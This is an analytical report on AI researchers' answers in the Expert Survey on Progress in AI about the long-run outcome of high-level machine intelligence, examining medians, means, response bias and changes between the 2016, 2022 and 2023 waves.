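# How likely AI researchers think a good long-run outcome from human-level AI is

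## The survey question and who answered it

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a survey of people who publish at the leading venues in artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs it with outside collaborators, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts led all four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Many of the questions are about when machines will be able to do particular things, such as fold laundry, write a bestseller or do a surgeon's job. For another question, respondents suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

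The bottom of that scale, where the example is human extinction, has had most of the public attention. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists press pieces that cite that wave, including one from The New York Times headlined "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". The same respondents also put probability on the top of the scale, but those figures are much less widely known.

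### Why ask AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, October 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 waves together. Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are in a good position to make educated guesses because they know the technology well and have watched it develop. But the researchers are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and they may know little about the non-technical forces that will shape AI's effects on the world. Not knowing about those forces matters more for the outcome question than for the timing questions, because whether very capable machines turn out well for humanity depends on ownership, law and war at least as much as on engineering.

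No single figure from the survey deserves much trust as a prediction, because a change of wording can move a forecast by almost seventy years. In 2023 the organisers asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at all tasks, and others when machines would outperform people in all occupations. The two events are nearly identical, but the combined forecast gave the first an even chance by 2047 and the second an even chance by 2116.

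In an earlier paper on the 2016 wave, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) made a somewhat bolder case. They conceded that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-running study, but pointed out that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, and that the average of many people's predictions tends to beat that of a randomly chosen person. Both points help with predicting when technical milestones will be reached, but it is harder to see how the regularity of technological progress helps anyone judge human welfare after an unprecedented event.

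Grace has a different defence, which seems to me the stronger one for a question like this.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace grants that the forecasts are probably unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, many people had assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, and even rough guesses show that this is false. Second, governments that speed up or slow down a technology are already relying on somebody's guess about the future. The first reason holds even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong, because the survey is still evidence of what researchers believe, and this applies to their hopes as well as their fears.

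### The wording

The outcome question uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the organisers of the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire define first. They say HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The organisers deliberately made this definition stricter than the one in an earlier survey, which required only that a machine handle most human professions about as well as a typical person.

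Respondents then assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and judge how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They assign a probability to each of five outcomes. The top one is "extremely good", with "rapid growth in human flourishing" as its example, and the bottom one is "extremely bad", with "human extinction" as its example. Between them come "on balance good" and "on balance bad", with "more or less neutral" in the middle. The organisers had used the same definition and question in 2016 (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016).

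So every respondent works under four conditions:

- HLMI exists. A researcher who doubts that it will ever arrive has to set the doubt aside, which makes the answers conditional probabilities. Someone who gives HLMI an even chance of ever existing, and gives an extremely good outcome 20% if it does, believes in a 10% chance of both together.
- The impact is on humanity. Animals, and the machines themselves, do not enter into it except through their effect on people.
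- The impact is the long-run one. A bad decade for workers counts only as far as it weighs against everything that comes after.
- The five numbers add to 100%, so a respondent can raise one only by lowering another.

Respondents have to make their own assumptions about the rest, including when HLMI will arrive. In 2023, individual forecasts ranged from a few years away to beyond the end of the century. A researcher who pictures HLMI arriving in 2030, under today's laws and governments, is judging a different event from one who pictures it in 2150. Respondents also have to assume how widely people will use the machines, since the effect on humanity depends heavily on this. Under the instruction about feasibility, HLMI exists as soon as machines could do all the work, even if law or habit keeps people in their jobs.

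The questionnaire does not define the "long run", which could mean fifty years or a million, or specify a baseline. A respondent might compare the future with life today, with life in the same future year had nobody built HLMI, or with the best that humanity could have managed. The word "impact" suggests the second reading, since an impact is a difference that something makes, but a busy researcher may well not read the question that closely.

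### One future, several answers

The line between "on balance good" and "extremely good" is probably the hardest to place, because "rapid growth in human flourishing" describes a speed and doesn't specify how much flourishing counts as extreme. Extinction, at the other end of the scale, is at least an event people could recognise.

Respondents could expect the same future and rate it differently. For example, machines might help to cure cancer, dementia and most infections, and the world's output might grow tenfold, but a small group might own nearly all the machines. Everyone else would live longer and more comfortably than people do now, but they would depend on what the owners or the state passed on to them and have no economic leverage. A respondent who looks at health and income could call this future extremely good, one who subtracts something for the inequality could call it good on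 balance, and one who cares most about who holds power could call it bad. Inequality is a common worry. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 71% of those asked thought that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Or suppose the gains come slowly. Life improves at roughly the pace of the twentieth century, and after three hundred years people are healthier, freer and richer than anyone alive today. This outcome is extremely good if judged by where it ends up, but it may not be if the improvement has to be "rapid". And a respondent who thinks humanity would have got there without HLMI has grounds for answering "more or less neutral".

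In a third hypothetical case, HLMI sets off two decades of war that kill tens of millions of people, followed by centuries of peace and plenty. The phrases "overall" and "in the long run" both suggest one of the good categories, but the question doesn't specify how much weight to give the deaths.

These differences can move the averages. Two researchers might expect exactly the same things to happen, with a 60% chance of the first future, the rich and unequal one, and no other route to an extremely good outcome. If one enters the 60% under "extremely good" and the other enters it under "on balance good", their average for "extremely good" is 30%, and they appear to disagree deeply about AI. Adding the two good categories together removes the discrepancy in this case, because both researchers then show 60%. It does not solve the problem for the slow future, which researchers could classify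 as either good or neutral.

The organisers tested their questions by having people take the survey while talking aloud about what they thought each question meant. Such interviews can catch a question that people misread, but they help less when a question has several fair readings. The 2022 questionnaire also included an optional box for comments on how the respondent had interpreted the outcome question. The organisers asked the timing questions in two forms to measure the effect of wording, but everyone who reached the outcome question got the same version, so it is unknown how much another wording would shift the "extremely good" figure.

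### The three waves

For each wave, the organisers emailed researchers who had published papers the previous year. In 2016 and 2022 they took names from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) and ICML. In 2023 they added a third machine learning conference (ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

| Wave | Dates | Venues | Researchers contacted | Respondents | Response rate | Answered the outcome question |
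|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May–28 June | NIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | no separate count |
| 2022 | 12 June–3 August | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 559 |
| 2023 | 5–24 October | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2,704 |

The 2023 contact figure leaves out 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed. The 2022 figure is smaller than the size of the two conferences would suggest because the organisers and another survey team each took a random half of the list of authors.

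The last column needs some care because not every respondent answered this question. In 2016 respondents received random subsets of the questions, so the number who answered this one may be well below 352. In 2022 about a quarter of respondents did not answer it, probably mostly because they had already left the survey, which only 73% finished. In 2023 the outcome question was the only one that nobody could skip, and 97% of respondents answered it. The 2023 wave is therefore by far the most reliable of the three as a record of its respondents' views.

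Those who replied may not resemble the 85% who did not. Response rates like these are ordinary for big surveys of specialists. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. To keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part, they described the topic in the 2023 invitations only as the future of AI progress, sent repeated reminders and offered each participant $50. They chose to pay participants after a pilot in which a paid group replied at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid one. Only about 10% of respondents said that they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts and campaigners cannot have made up most of the sample. Women and highly cited authors were among the groups less likely to reply.

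Broader recruitment in 2023 seems to have made little difference to the results, though it could have brought in a different kind of researcher. That year, 58% of participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. AI Impacts has since published the 2024 wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The organisers summarise these hundreds or thousands of answers with two averages. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. If five researchers give an extremely good outcome 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is 25%, and most of the difference comes from the 90% answer.

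## How much probability researchers give to good outcomes

On average, respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes about twice as likely as bad ones. They gave the two good categories 52% between them and the two bad categories 27%, and they left 21% for "more or less neutral". But at least half of them gave an extremely good outcome a chance of 10% or less. AI Impacts published both kinds of average:

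| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| Sum of the column | 100% | 75% |

The mean probability for "extremely good" was 23%, more than twice the median of 10%, because a minority of respondents gave it a very high probability. Half the respondents gave at most 10%, so the other half must have averaged at least 36%. Grace and colleagues charted 800 randomly chosen answers, which range from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic.

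The mean for "extremely bad" is also higher than the median, though by a smaller margin, while the mean and median of each of the three middle categories are within four percentage points of each other. The choice of average therefore matters a lot for the extreme categories. The median better reflects how likely a typical researcher thinks an extremely good outcome is. The mean pools everyone's forecasts and gives full weight to the enthusiasts' high numbers.

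### Why the medians don't add up

The medians for the two good categories were 10% and 25%, but adding them does not show that the typical researcher gives good outcomes a 35% chance. The medians for all five categories add up to only 75%, even though each respondent's own five numbers added up to 100%.

Three invented respondents are enough to reproduce the problem. Their medians are the same as those in the real survey:

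| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Good in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 70% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 60% |
| C | 5% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Median | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 60% |
| Mean | 25% | 28% | 20% | 18% | 8% | 53% |

The median answer for "extremely good" is B's 10%, and the median for "on balance good" is C's 25%. Adding them gives 35%, which combines two people's answers and matches nobody's total. The correct method is to add each person's two answers first and then take the median of the totals. The totals are 70%, 60% and 30%, so the median respondent gives good outcomes a 60% probability. A and B both think a good outcome is likely, but A puts most of that probability in one category and B puts most of it in the other, so each category's median misses a large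 part of it.

Means, unlike medians, can be added. In the example, the three totals for good outcomes sum to 160, so their mean is about 53%. Adding the separate means, 25% and just over 28%, gives the same answer. The real survey's means of 23% and 29% can therefore be added to give a mean of about 52% for good outcomes. Grace and colleagues do not report the median of respondents' combined totals, and it can't be calculated from the five separate medians.

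### Leaning towards good and being confident of it

In 2023, 68% of respondents gave the two good categories more total probability than the two bad ones. The other 32% gave the bad categories more probability or gave good and bad outcomes equal probability.

The 68% is the share of people who are net optimists, meaning that they give good outcomes more probability than bad ones, but it doesn't measure how much more. Someone who gives good outcomes 35%, neutral ones 35% and bad ones 30% is a net optimist, and so is someone who gives good outcomes 95%.

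The share of net optimists supports the claim that most researchers lean towards good outcomes, and the mean probability they give to a good outcome is 52%. Neither figure shows that the typical researcher is confident of a good outcome. The mean would be 52% if every respondent said 52%, and also if half of them said 90% and the other half said 14%.

The published medians show that at least half of respondents gave a "more or less neutral" outcome a probability of 20% or more, which left at most 80% for good outcomes. The median probability given to good outcomes was therefore no higher than 80%, and it could have been much lower.

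Some press coverage has mistaken mean probabilities for shares of researchers. The technology news site The Decoder reported that 52% of respondents "expect positive or even very positive (23%) effects" and that 9% expect extremely negative ones. All three figures are mean probabilities. The share of respondents who leaned towards good outcomes was 68%. The 23% is the mean probability respondents gave to rapid growth in human flourishing, not the share who expect it.

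### Differences between groups

In an appendix, Grace and colleagues give the 2023 medians separately by sector, by where respondents studied as undergraduates and by how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In every group the median was 20% for "more or less neutral" and 5% for "extremely bad", so the groups differ only in the other three categories:

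| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | On balance bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 12.75% | 30% | 15% |
| Academia | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Studied in Asia | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Studied in North America | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Studied elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Had thought more | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| Had thought less | 10% | 30% | 12% |

Respondents who had studied in Asia were somewhat more hopeful than the rest, with higher medians in both good categories and a lower one for "on balance bad". Researchers in industry were slightly more hopeful than academics. These differences are small, and rounding may exaggerate them. If most respondents answer in multiples of five, a slight shift in opinion can move a median from 10% to 15%.

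Grace and colleagues report that women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both positive and negative, but they give no figures. They used public information to guess the gender of 369 randomly chosen respondents, and only around one in ten researchers was a woman. The finding therefore probably depends on the answers of a few dozen women.

Grace and colleagues report figures by seniority only for the bad end of the scale. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least twenty years in their field. They conclude that seniority had little effect, although the ten-point gap for long-serving researchers is not trivial. That gap does not necessarily mean these researchers are more hopeful, because the probability they did not give to "extremely bad" could have gone to any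 of the other four categories.

The evidence on how researchers' outlook varies with prior thought about the subject is contradictory. Besides the medians, Grace and colleagues report the share of each group that put more than a 10% probability on each extreme outcome. Among the 1,113 respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, 41% put more than 10% on "extremely good" and 71% on "extremely bad". Among the 621 who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the shares were 68% and 34%. By these figures, respondents who had thought more about the subject were much more pessimistic.

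But the medians rule this out. If the median for "extremely good" among people who had thought more was 15%, at least half of them gave it more than 10%, so the share who did cannot be 41%. If their median for "extremely bad" was 5%, no more than half of them gave it more than 5%, so 71% cannot have given it more than 10%. Swapping the two groups would fix the shares for "extremely good" but not those for "extremely bad".

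The medians are more likely to be right than the shares. The shares imply that about 1,000 people in these two groups gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10%. But only 38% of all respondents, or about 1,030 people, gave it 10% or more. If the shares were right, almost none of the roughly 970 people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount would have done so, which is hard to believe.

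The preprint that Grace and colleagues released in January 2024, before peer review, already contained the same conflict. Anyone could settle the matter by recalculating the shares, since the anonymised answers are public and AI Impacts released open-source code with its reanalysis of the 2023 survey in December 2024. Until someone does, it is safest to draw no conclusion about whether thinking more about the subject makes researchers more or less hopeful. Even a correct comparison would be hard to interpret, as Grace and colleagues point out, because worry leads some people to think a lot about AI's impacts.

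### Could uneven participation shift the figures?

Women took part at about 66% of the base rate, according to AI Impacts' FAQ. Since they expected less extreme outcomes, a survey with a proportionate share of women would have slightly lower means for both "extremely good" and "extremely bad".

Correcting for women's lower response rate would barely change the mean. Suppose women were 10% of the researchers contacted but 6.6% of those who replied, and suppose the probability they gave an extremely good outcome was on average 20 percentage points lower than men's, which would be a very large gap. The correction would then lower the mean by only about 0.7 points, from 23% to a little over 22%. The mean for good outcomes as a whole might fall even less, because women may have given some of that probability to "on balance good" instead.

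Other imbalances probably have the opposite effect, lowering the good-outcome figures slightly, because they underrepresent groups that were a little more hopeful than average. People in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate, and researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Reweighting the three regions can't move the median for "extremely good" outside the range of 10% to 15%, because the median of a combined group always lies between the medians of its parts.

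Reweighting cannot correct for researchers who skip a survey because of their opinions. When Grace presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks and so "may not have opened the survey". If so, the survey understates how many researchers are unworried. It might also understate how optimistic researchers are, though some may be unworried because they expect HLMI to make little difference either way.

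Dislike of the organisers might also keep people from taking the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted a critic of effective altruism's influence on AI policy. Effective altruism is a movement that has worked a lot on reducing catastrophic risks. Grace conceded in the same article that criticism of the organisers as effective altruists was "probably hard to head off".

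In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that few people could have decided whether to take part based on the questions. The invitations were vague, and only about 15% of those who looked at any questions left without answering one. Those people could have seen at most three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. Response rates did not differ systematically, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment. Of twelve non-respondents who gave their reasons in 2024, two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

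This is a fairly good defence against the charge that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey, but the most direct checks in Grace's FAQ cover only bad outcomes. In one, Grace looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject, since they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern. Their median answer on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. In another, Grace assumed that the people who dropped out or skipped questions were the least concerned of all, and found that the medians for extinction and for "extremely bad" would still be 5%.

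The group medians allow a rough check of whether people with a special interest in AI's impacts are responsible for the good-outcome figures. Respondents who had thought less about the subject gave an extremely good outcome a median of 10%, the same as the whole sample, and gave "on balance good" a median of 30%, compared with 25% for the whole sample. The evidence on prior thought is contradictory, but if the medians are right, people with a special interest are not responsible for these figures either.

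The finding that most researchers lean towards good outcomes would also hold even if net optimists had been twice as likely to reply as everyone else. The 68 net optimists in every 100 respondents would then count as 34, against the other 32, so net optimists would still be just over half of the researchers contacted. The survey's critics mostly suspect the opposite bias. If everyone else had been twice as likely to reply as net optimists, the true share of net optimists would be about 81%.

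## How the answers changed between surveys

The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. The table gives the median for each category, followed by the mean in brackets where available. It also includes a separate 2019 survey that Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

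| Survey | Answers | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 354 | 20% (27%) | 25% (30%) | 20% (20%) | 10% (14%) | 5% (9%) |
| 2019 (separate) | 373 | 20% | 27% | 16% (18%) | 10% (16%) | 2% (7%) |
| 2022 | 559 | 10% (24%) | 20% (26%) | 15% (18%) | 10% (17%) | 5% (14%) |
| 2023 | 2,704 | 10% (23%) | 25% (29%) | 20% (21%) | 15% (18%) | 5% (9%) |

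The organisers did not report separately how many people answered the outcome question in 2016. Zhang and colleagues compared 727 answers from 2016 and 2019, of which 373 came from 2019. That leaves about 354 from 2016, so nearly everyone who took part that year must have answered the question.

The means changed differently from the medians between 2016 and 2022. The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell by half, while the median for "extremely bad" did not rise. In the means, which AI Impacts published for 2016 alongside those for 2022, "extremely good" fell only from 27% to 24%, and "extremely bad" rose from 9% to 14%.

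### How a small shift can halve a median

Both descriptions are arithmetically correct. They differ because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay the same for a long time and then jump.

Suppose that 44 of every 100 respondents in 2016 gave an extremely good outcome 10% or less, 5 gave it 15%, and 51 gave it 20% or more, many of them exactly 20%. If seven of the people who said 20% had said 10% instead, the median would have fallen from 20% to 10%, but the mean would have fallen by only 0.7 percentage points. The real mean fell by about three points, so answers probably shifted more than in this example, but by much less than half.

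The median chance that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, even though the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, according to Grace and colleagues. The drop didn't move the median because both shares are below half.

Chance differences in who replied could just about explain the 2022 median, which was half the earlier figure. In the invented example, the share of people answering 10% or less rises by seven points. If researchers' views had not changed, two random samples of 354 and 559 people would differ by that much about one time in 25. Chance is a poor explanation for the whole sequence, though, because two surveys gave 20% and the next two gave 10%, the last of them with 2,704 answers.

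The three-point fall in the mean is harder to distinguish from chance. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is plausible given how spread out they are, the means of samples of these sizes would differ by three points or more about one time in ten by chance alone.

### Did researchers become less optimistic?

Grace and colleagues conclude that researchers seem to have become "somewhat less optimistic" between 2016 and 2022. Their main evidence, the halved median, is weak for the reasons above, but the other figures support the same conclusion.

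Adding the means for the two good categories, and doing the same for the two bad ones, avoids the trouble with medians. It is also possible to combine all five categories into one score, as Zhang and colleagues did. They counted an extremely good outcome as 2, a good one as 1, a neutral one as 0, a bad one as −1 and an extremely bad one as −2, and weighted each by its probability. Someone who gives "extremely good" and "more or less neutral" 50% each scores 1. Zhang and colleagues calculated scores of 0.52 for 2016 and 0.59 for 2019. The published means for 2016 also give 0.52, so the same calculation should work for the later waves:

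| Survey | Good outcomes (mean) | Bad outcomes (mean) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 57% | 23% | 0.52 |
| 2019 (separate) | 59% | 23% | 0.59 |
| 2022 | 50% | 31% | 0.29 |
| 2023 | 52% | 27% | 0.39 |

The scoring is arbitrary, since it treats human extinction as exactly as bad as rapid flourishing is good, and many people would disagree. But the total probabilities of good and bad outcomes don't depend on the scoring, and they show the same shift. Between 2016 and 2022, the probability of a good outcome fell by about seven percentage points and that of a bad outcome rose by about eight.

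Sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall of 0.23 between 2016 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues put the standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from surveying a sample instead of everyone, at 0.038 for the 2016 score. Individual scores range from −2 to 2, so the standard error for 2022 can be at most about 0.085, however much the respondents disagreed. Even at that maximum, the fall is about two and a half times the combined standard error of the two scores. If answers were about as spread out in 2022 as in 2016, it is more than four times the combined error.

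Answers to other questions moved in the same direction. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2016, 39% called this an important problem or one of the most important in the field, compared with 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. These answers are only indirect evidence, since someone can want more safety research and still expect things to go well, but they make it less likely that the change in answers to the outcome question is a quirk of that question.

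Respondents therefore seem to have become somewhat less optimistic, though their optimism did not fall by half. It fell in both good categories, and much of the decline reflected greater fear of a disaster.

### New opinions or new people?

The averages may have fallen because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers replied. The second is a serious possibility because the field grew so fast. The organisers contacted 1,634 authors in 2016. Half of the 2022 list was about 4,271 people, so the two conferences must have had at least 8,500 authors in total. Even if all 1,634 people from 2016 had still been publishing there, they would have made up less than a fifth of the 2022 authors.

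In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had entered it since 2018. The 2016 and 2023 answers therefore come largely from two generations of researchers.

A change in where researchers come from cannot explain the lower median. No regional group had a median above 15% in 2023, so no mixture of them could have a median of 20%. The mix also shifted toward the more hopeful group, people who had studied in Asia, which should have raised the figures slightly. Among respondents whose region is known, this group made up about 33% in 2016 and 39% of those who forecast the arrival of HLMI in 2023.

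The best way to test whether views changed is to ask the same people twice, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019 when they wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016. Sixty-eight people answered the outcome question both times, and their average score was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019. With so few people, a change of 0.1 in either direction could easily have gone undetected, but there is no sign that the 2016 respondents became more pessimistic over those three years.

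In 2022 AI Impacts again wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey, so that it could compare the same people's answers over time. Those answers would be direct evidence of whether individual researchers became less optimistic after 2019. The 2022 averages in the table can't settle this, because they come from the main sample. They could reflect researchers changing their minds, more cautious newcomers, or both.

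### Why 2019 is only a rough link

The 2019 survey seems comparable to the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It went to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, 20% of whom replied, and its outcome question had the same five categories. Of those who responded, 11% put all of their probability on the two good categories.

But Zhang and colleagues asked most of them about "human-level" instead of "high-level" machine intelligence. Human-level machine intelligence exists when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. ESPAI's definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Under the 2019 definition, people could still do a tenth of the tasks, or machines could be better than people but cost too much to replace them. Respondents might reasonably expect such a world to be less disruptive,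 which may be why the median for "extremely bad" was only 2%.

The people re-invited from 2016 saw the original definition, so their answers can be compared with those of people who saw the new one. The average score was about 0.63 under the new definition and 0.48 under the old one. This difference was not statistically significant, and Zhang and colleagues combined the two groups in their published results. But it is twice as large as the rise those combined results show, from 0.52 in 2016 to 0.59 in 2019, which was not significant either. So it would be a mistake to read that rise as growing optimism. AI Impacts also warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own.

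Zhang and colleagues did not publish means for the two good categories, but their other figures allow an estimate. The three published means add up to 41%, which leaves 59% for good outcomes. Combined with the score of 0.59, this implies a mean of 30% for "extremely good", give or take a few points. That is close to the 27% in 2016, so the 2019 survey gives no reason to think that the decline had begun by then.

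### From 2022 to 2023

Between the second and third waves, OpenAI released ChatGPT, two widely signed public letters warned about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers' combined forecast of the year by which HLMI is 50% likely also moved up from 2060 to 2047.

The probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median stayed at 10%, and the mean went from 24% to 23%, a difference well within sampling error. The mean for "extremely bad" fell more, from 14% to 9%, and that probability moved to the three middle categories. The mean for good outcomes as a whole rose from 50% to 52%, entirely because the mean for "on balance good" rose.

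The 2022 survey closed in August, before ChatGPT was released, so the fall in optimism since 2016 cannot have been a reaction to ChatGPT. The fall also does not seem to have come from a belief that HLMI was getting closer, since the forecast date barely moved over that period, from 2061 to 2060. In 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, but the outlook improved a little.

The fall from 14% to 9% is too large to be sampling error, since it is about three times the standard error even if answers were as spread out as the scale allows. A difference in who answered could account for some of it. Far more respondents did not answer the outcome question in 2022 than in 2023, and perhaps they were the least worried. But if all 179 people who did not answer in 2022 had answered 0%, that year's mean would still have been 10.6%, so this cannot explain the whole fall.

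The expansion from two venues to six is another possible cause. Grace and colleagues published a detailed comparison of the old and new venues, but it covers only forecasts of timing, so it does not show whether researchers from the added venues were less worried about catastrophe.

A fourth wave followed in 2024, and AI Impacts published its results after the report on the 2022 and 2023 waves came out. The tables here stop at 2023, the last wave in the peer-reviewed report. Grace says the organisers have used almost entirely identical questions every time, so the 2024 wave continues the series, which no other survey does.

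### Other surveys of hopes for AI

The outcome question itself is older than ESPAI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 that used nearly the same words and the same five categories. They invited four groups, and 170 of about 549 people replied. All the figures below are means:

| Group | Respondents | Extremely good | On balance good | Extremely bad |
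|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 28% | 25% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 31% | 30% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 24% | 28% | 18% |

The two lower groups consisted mainly of technical researchers and are the closest match to ESPAI's respondents. On average, they gave good outcomes a probability of 61% and 60%, slightly more than the 57% in ESPAI's 2016 wave. The overall average in the bottom row is less comparable because it depends heavily on the mix of groups. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and they gave an extremely bad outcome a 24% probability. The drop from 18% in the bottom row to 9% in ESPAI is therefore not good evidence that fear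 of catastrophe halved between 2013 and 2016.

The questions also differ. ESPAI's organisers tightened Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The earlier poll labelled the bottom category "existential catastrophe" and gave no example for the top category. ESPAI gave "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example for the top category, which may have made some respondents stricter about what counted as extremely good.

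A 2023 poll by The Generation Lab, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Twenty per cent were extremely optimistic and 52% somewhat optimistic, while 15% were somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. The 72% who were optimistic is close to ESPAI's 68% of net optimists in the same year. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the poll asked professors how optimistic they were without asking for probabilities or telling them to assume that machines can do everything. Nothing in ESPAI's figures corresponds to the 20% who were extremely optimistic.

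Researchers at University College London have since run a larger survey than ESPAI's 2023 wave, with about 4,250 respondents. Grace, who has an obvious interest in the comparison, points out in AI Impacts' FAQ that its response rate was 4%, against 15% for ESPAI, and that outsiders can't check how its organisers chose whom to invite. Any difference between the two surveys' results could easily come from who replied.

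The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, addresses that problem by questioning the same experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that this makes it possible to track how each person's beliefs change. Changes of mind can then be separated from changes in membership, which is not possible with ESPAI's main samples. But the panel's membership differs from that of ESPAI's samples, and it started too late to show how researchers' hopes changed between 2016 and 2022.

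## The good-outcome figures beside the extinction-risk figures

The best-known result of the 2023 wave is that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure comes from two parts of the survey. In the outcome question, the median for "extremely bad" was 5%. Near the end, respondents also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half of respondents got the general version, and about a quarter got each of the others.

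| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
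| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

On the control question, 51% of respondents gave a risk of 10% or more, compared with 47% on the general question. That small difference was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%, another case of a median jumping between round numbers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, recommends reporting the full ranges, 5% to 10% for the median and 9% to 19% for the mean.

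### Why the extinction answers are higher

The mean was 16.2% on the general extinction question and only 9% for "extremely bad", though one would expect the second figure to be higher. Respondents assume HLMI when they answer the outcome question, which ought to make catastrophe more likely, and "extremely bad" could include terrible futures in which humanity survives and keeps some control. Respondents don't make that assumption for the extinction questions, which also describe a narrower event.

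Disasters caused by weaker AI can't plausibly account for the gap. If respondents gave HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing, a 9% chance of disaster in those futures would add 7.2 points to the overall risk. The other 9 points would have to come from the 20% of futures without HLMI. That would require a 45% chance of extinction in those futures, making weaker AI five times as dangerous as HLMI.

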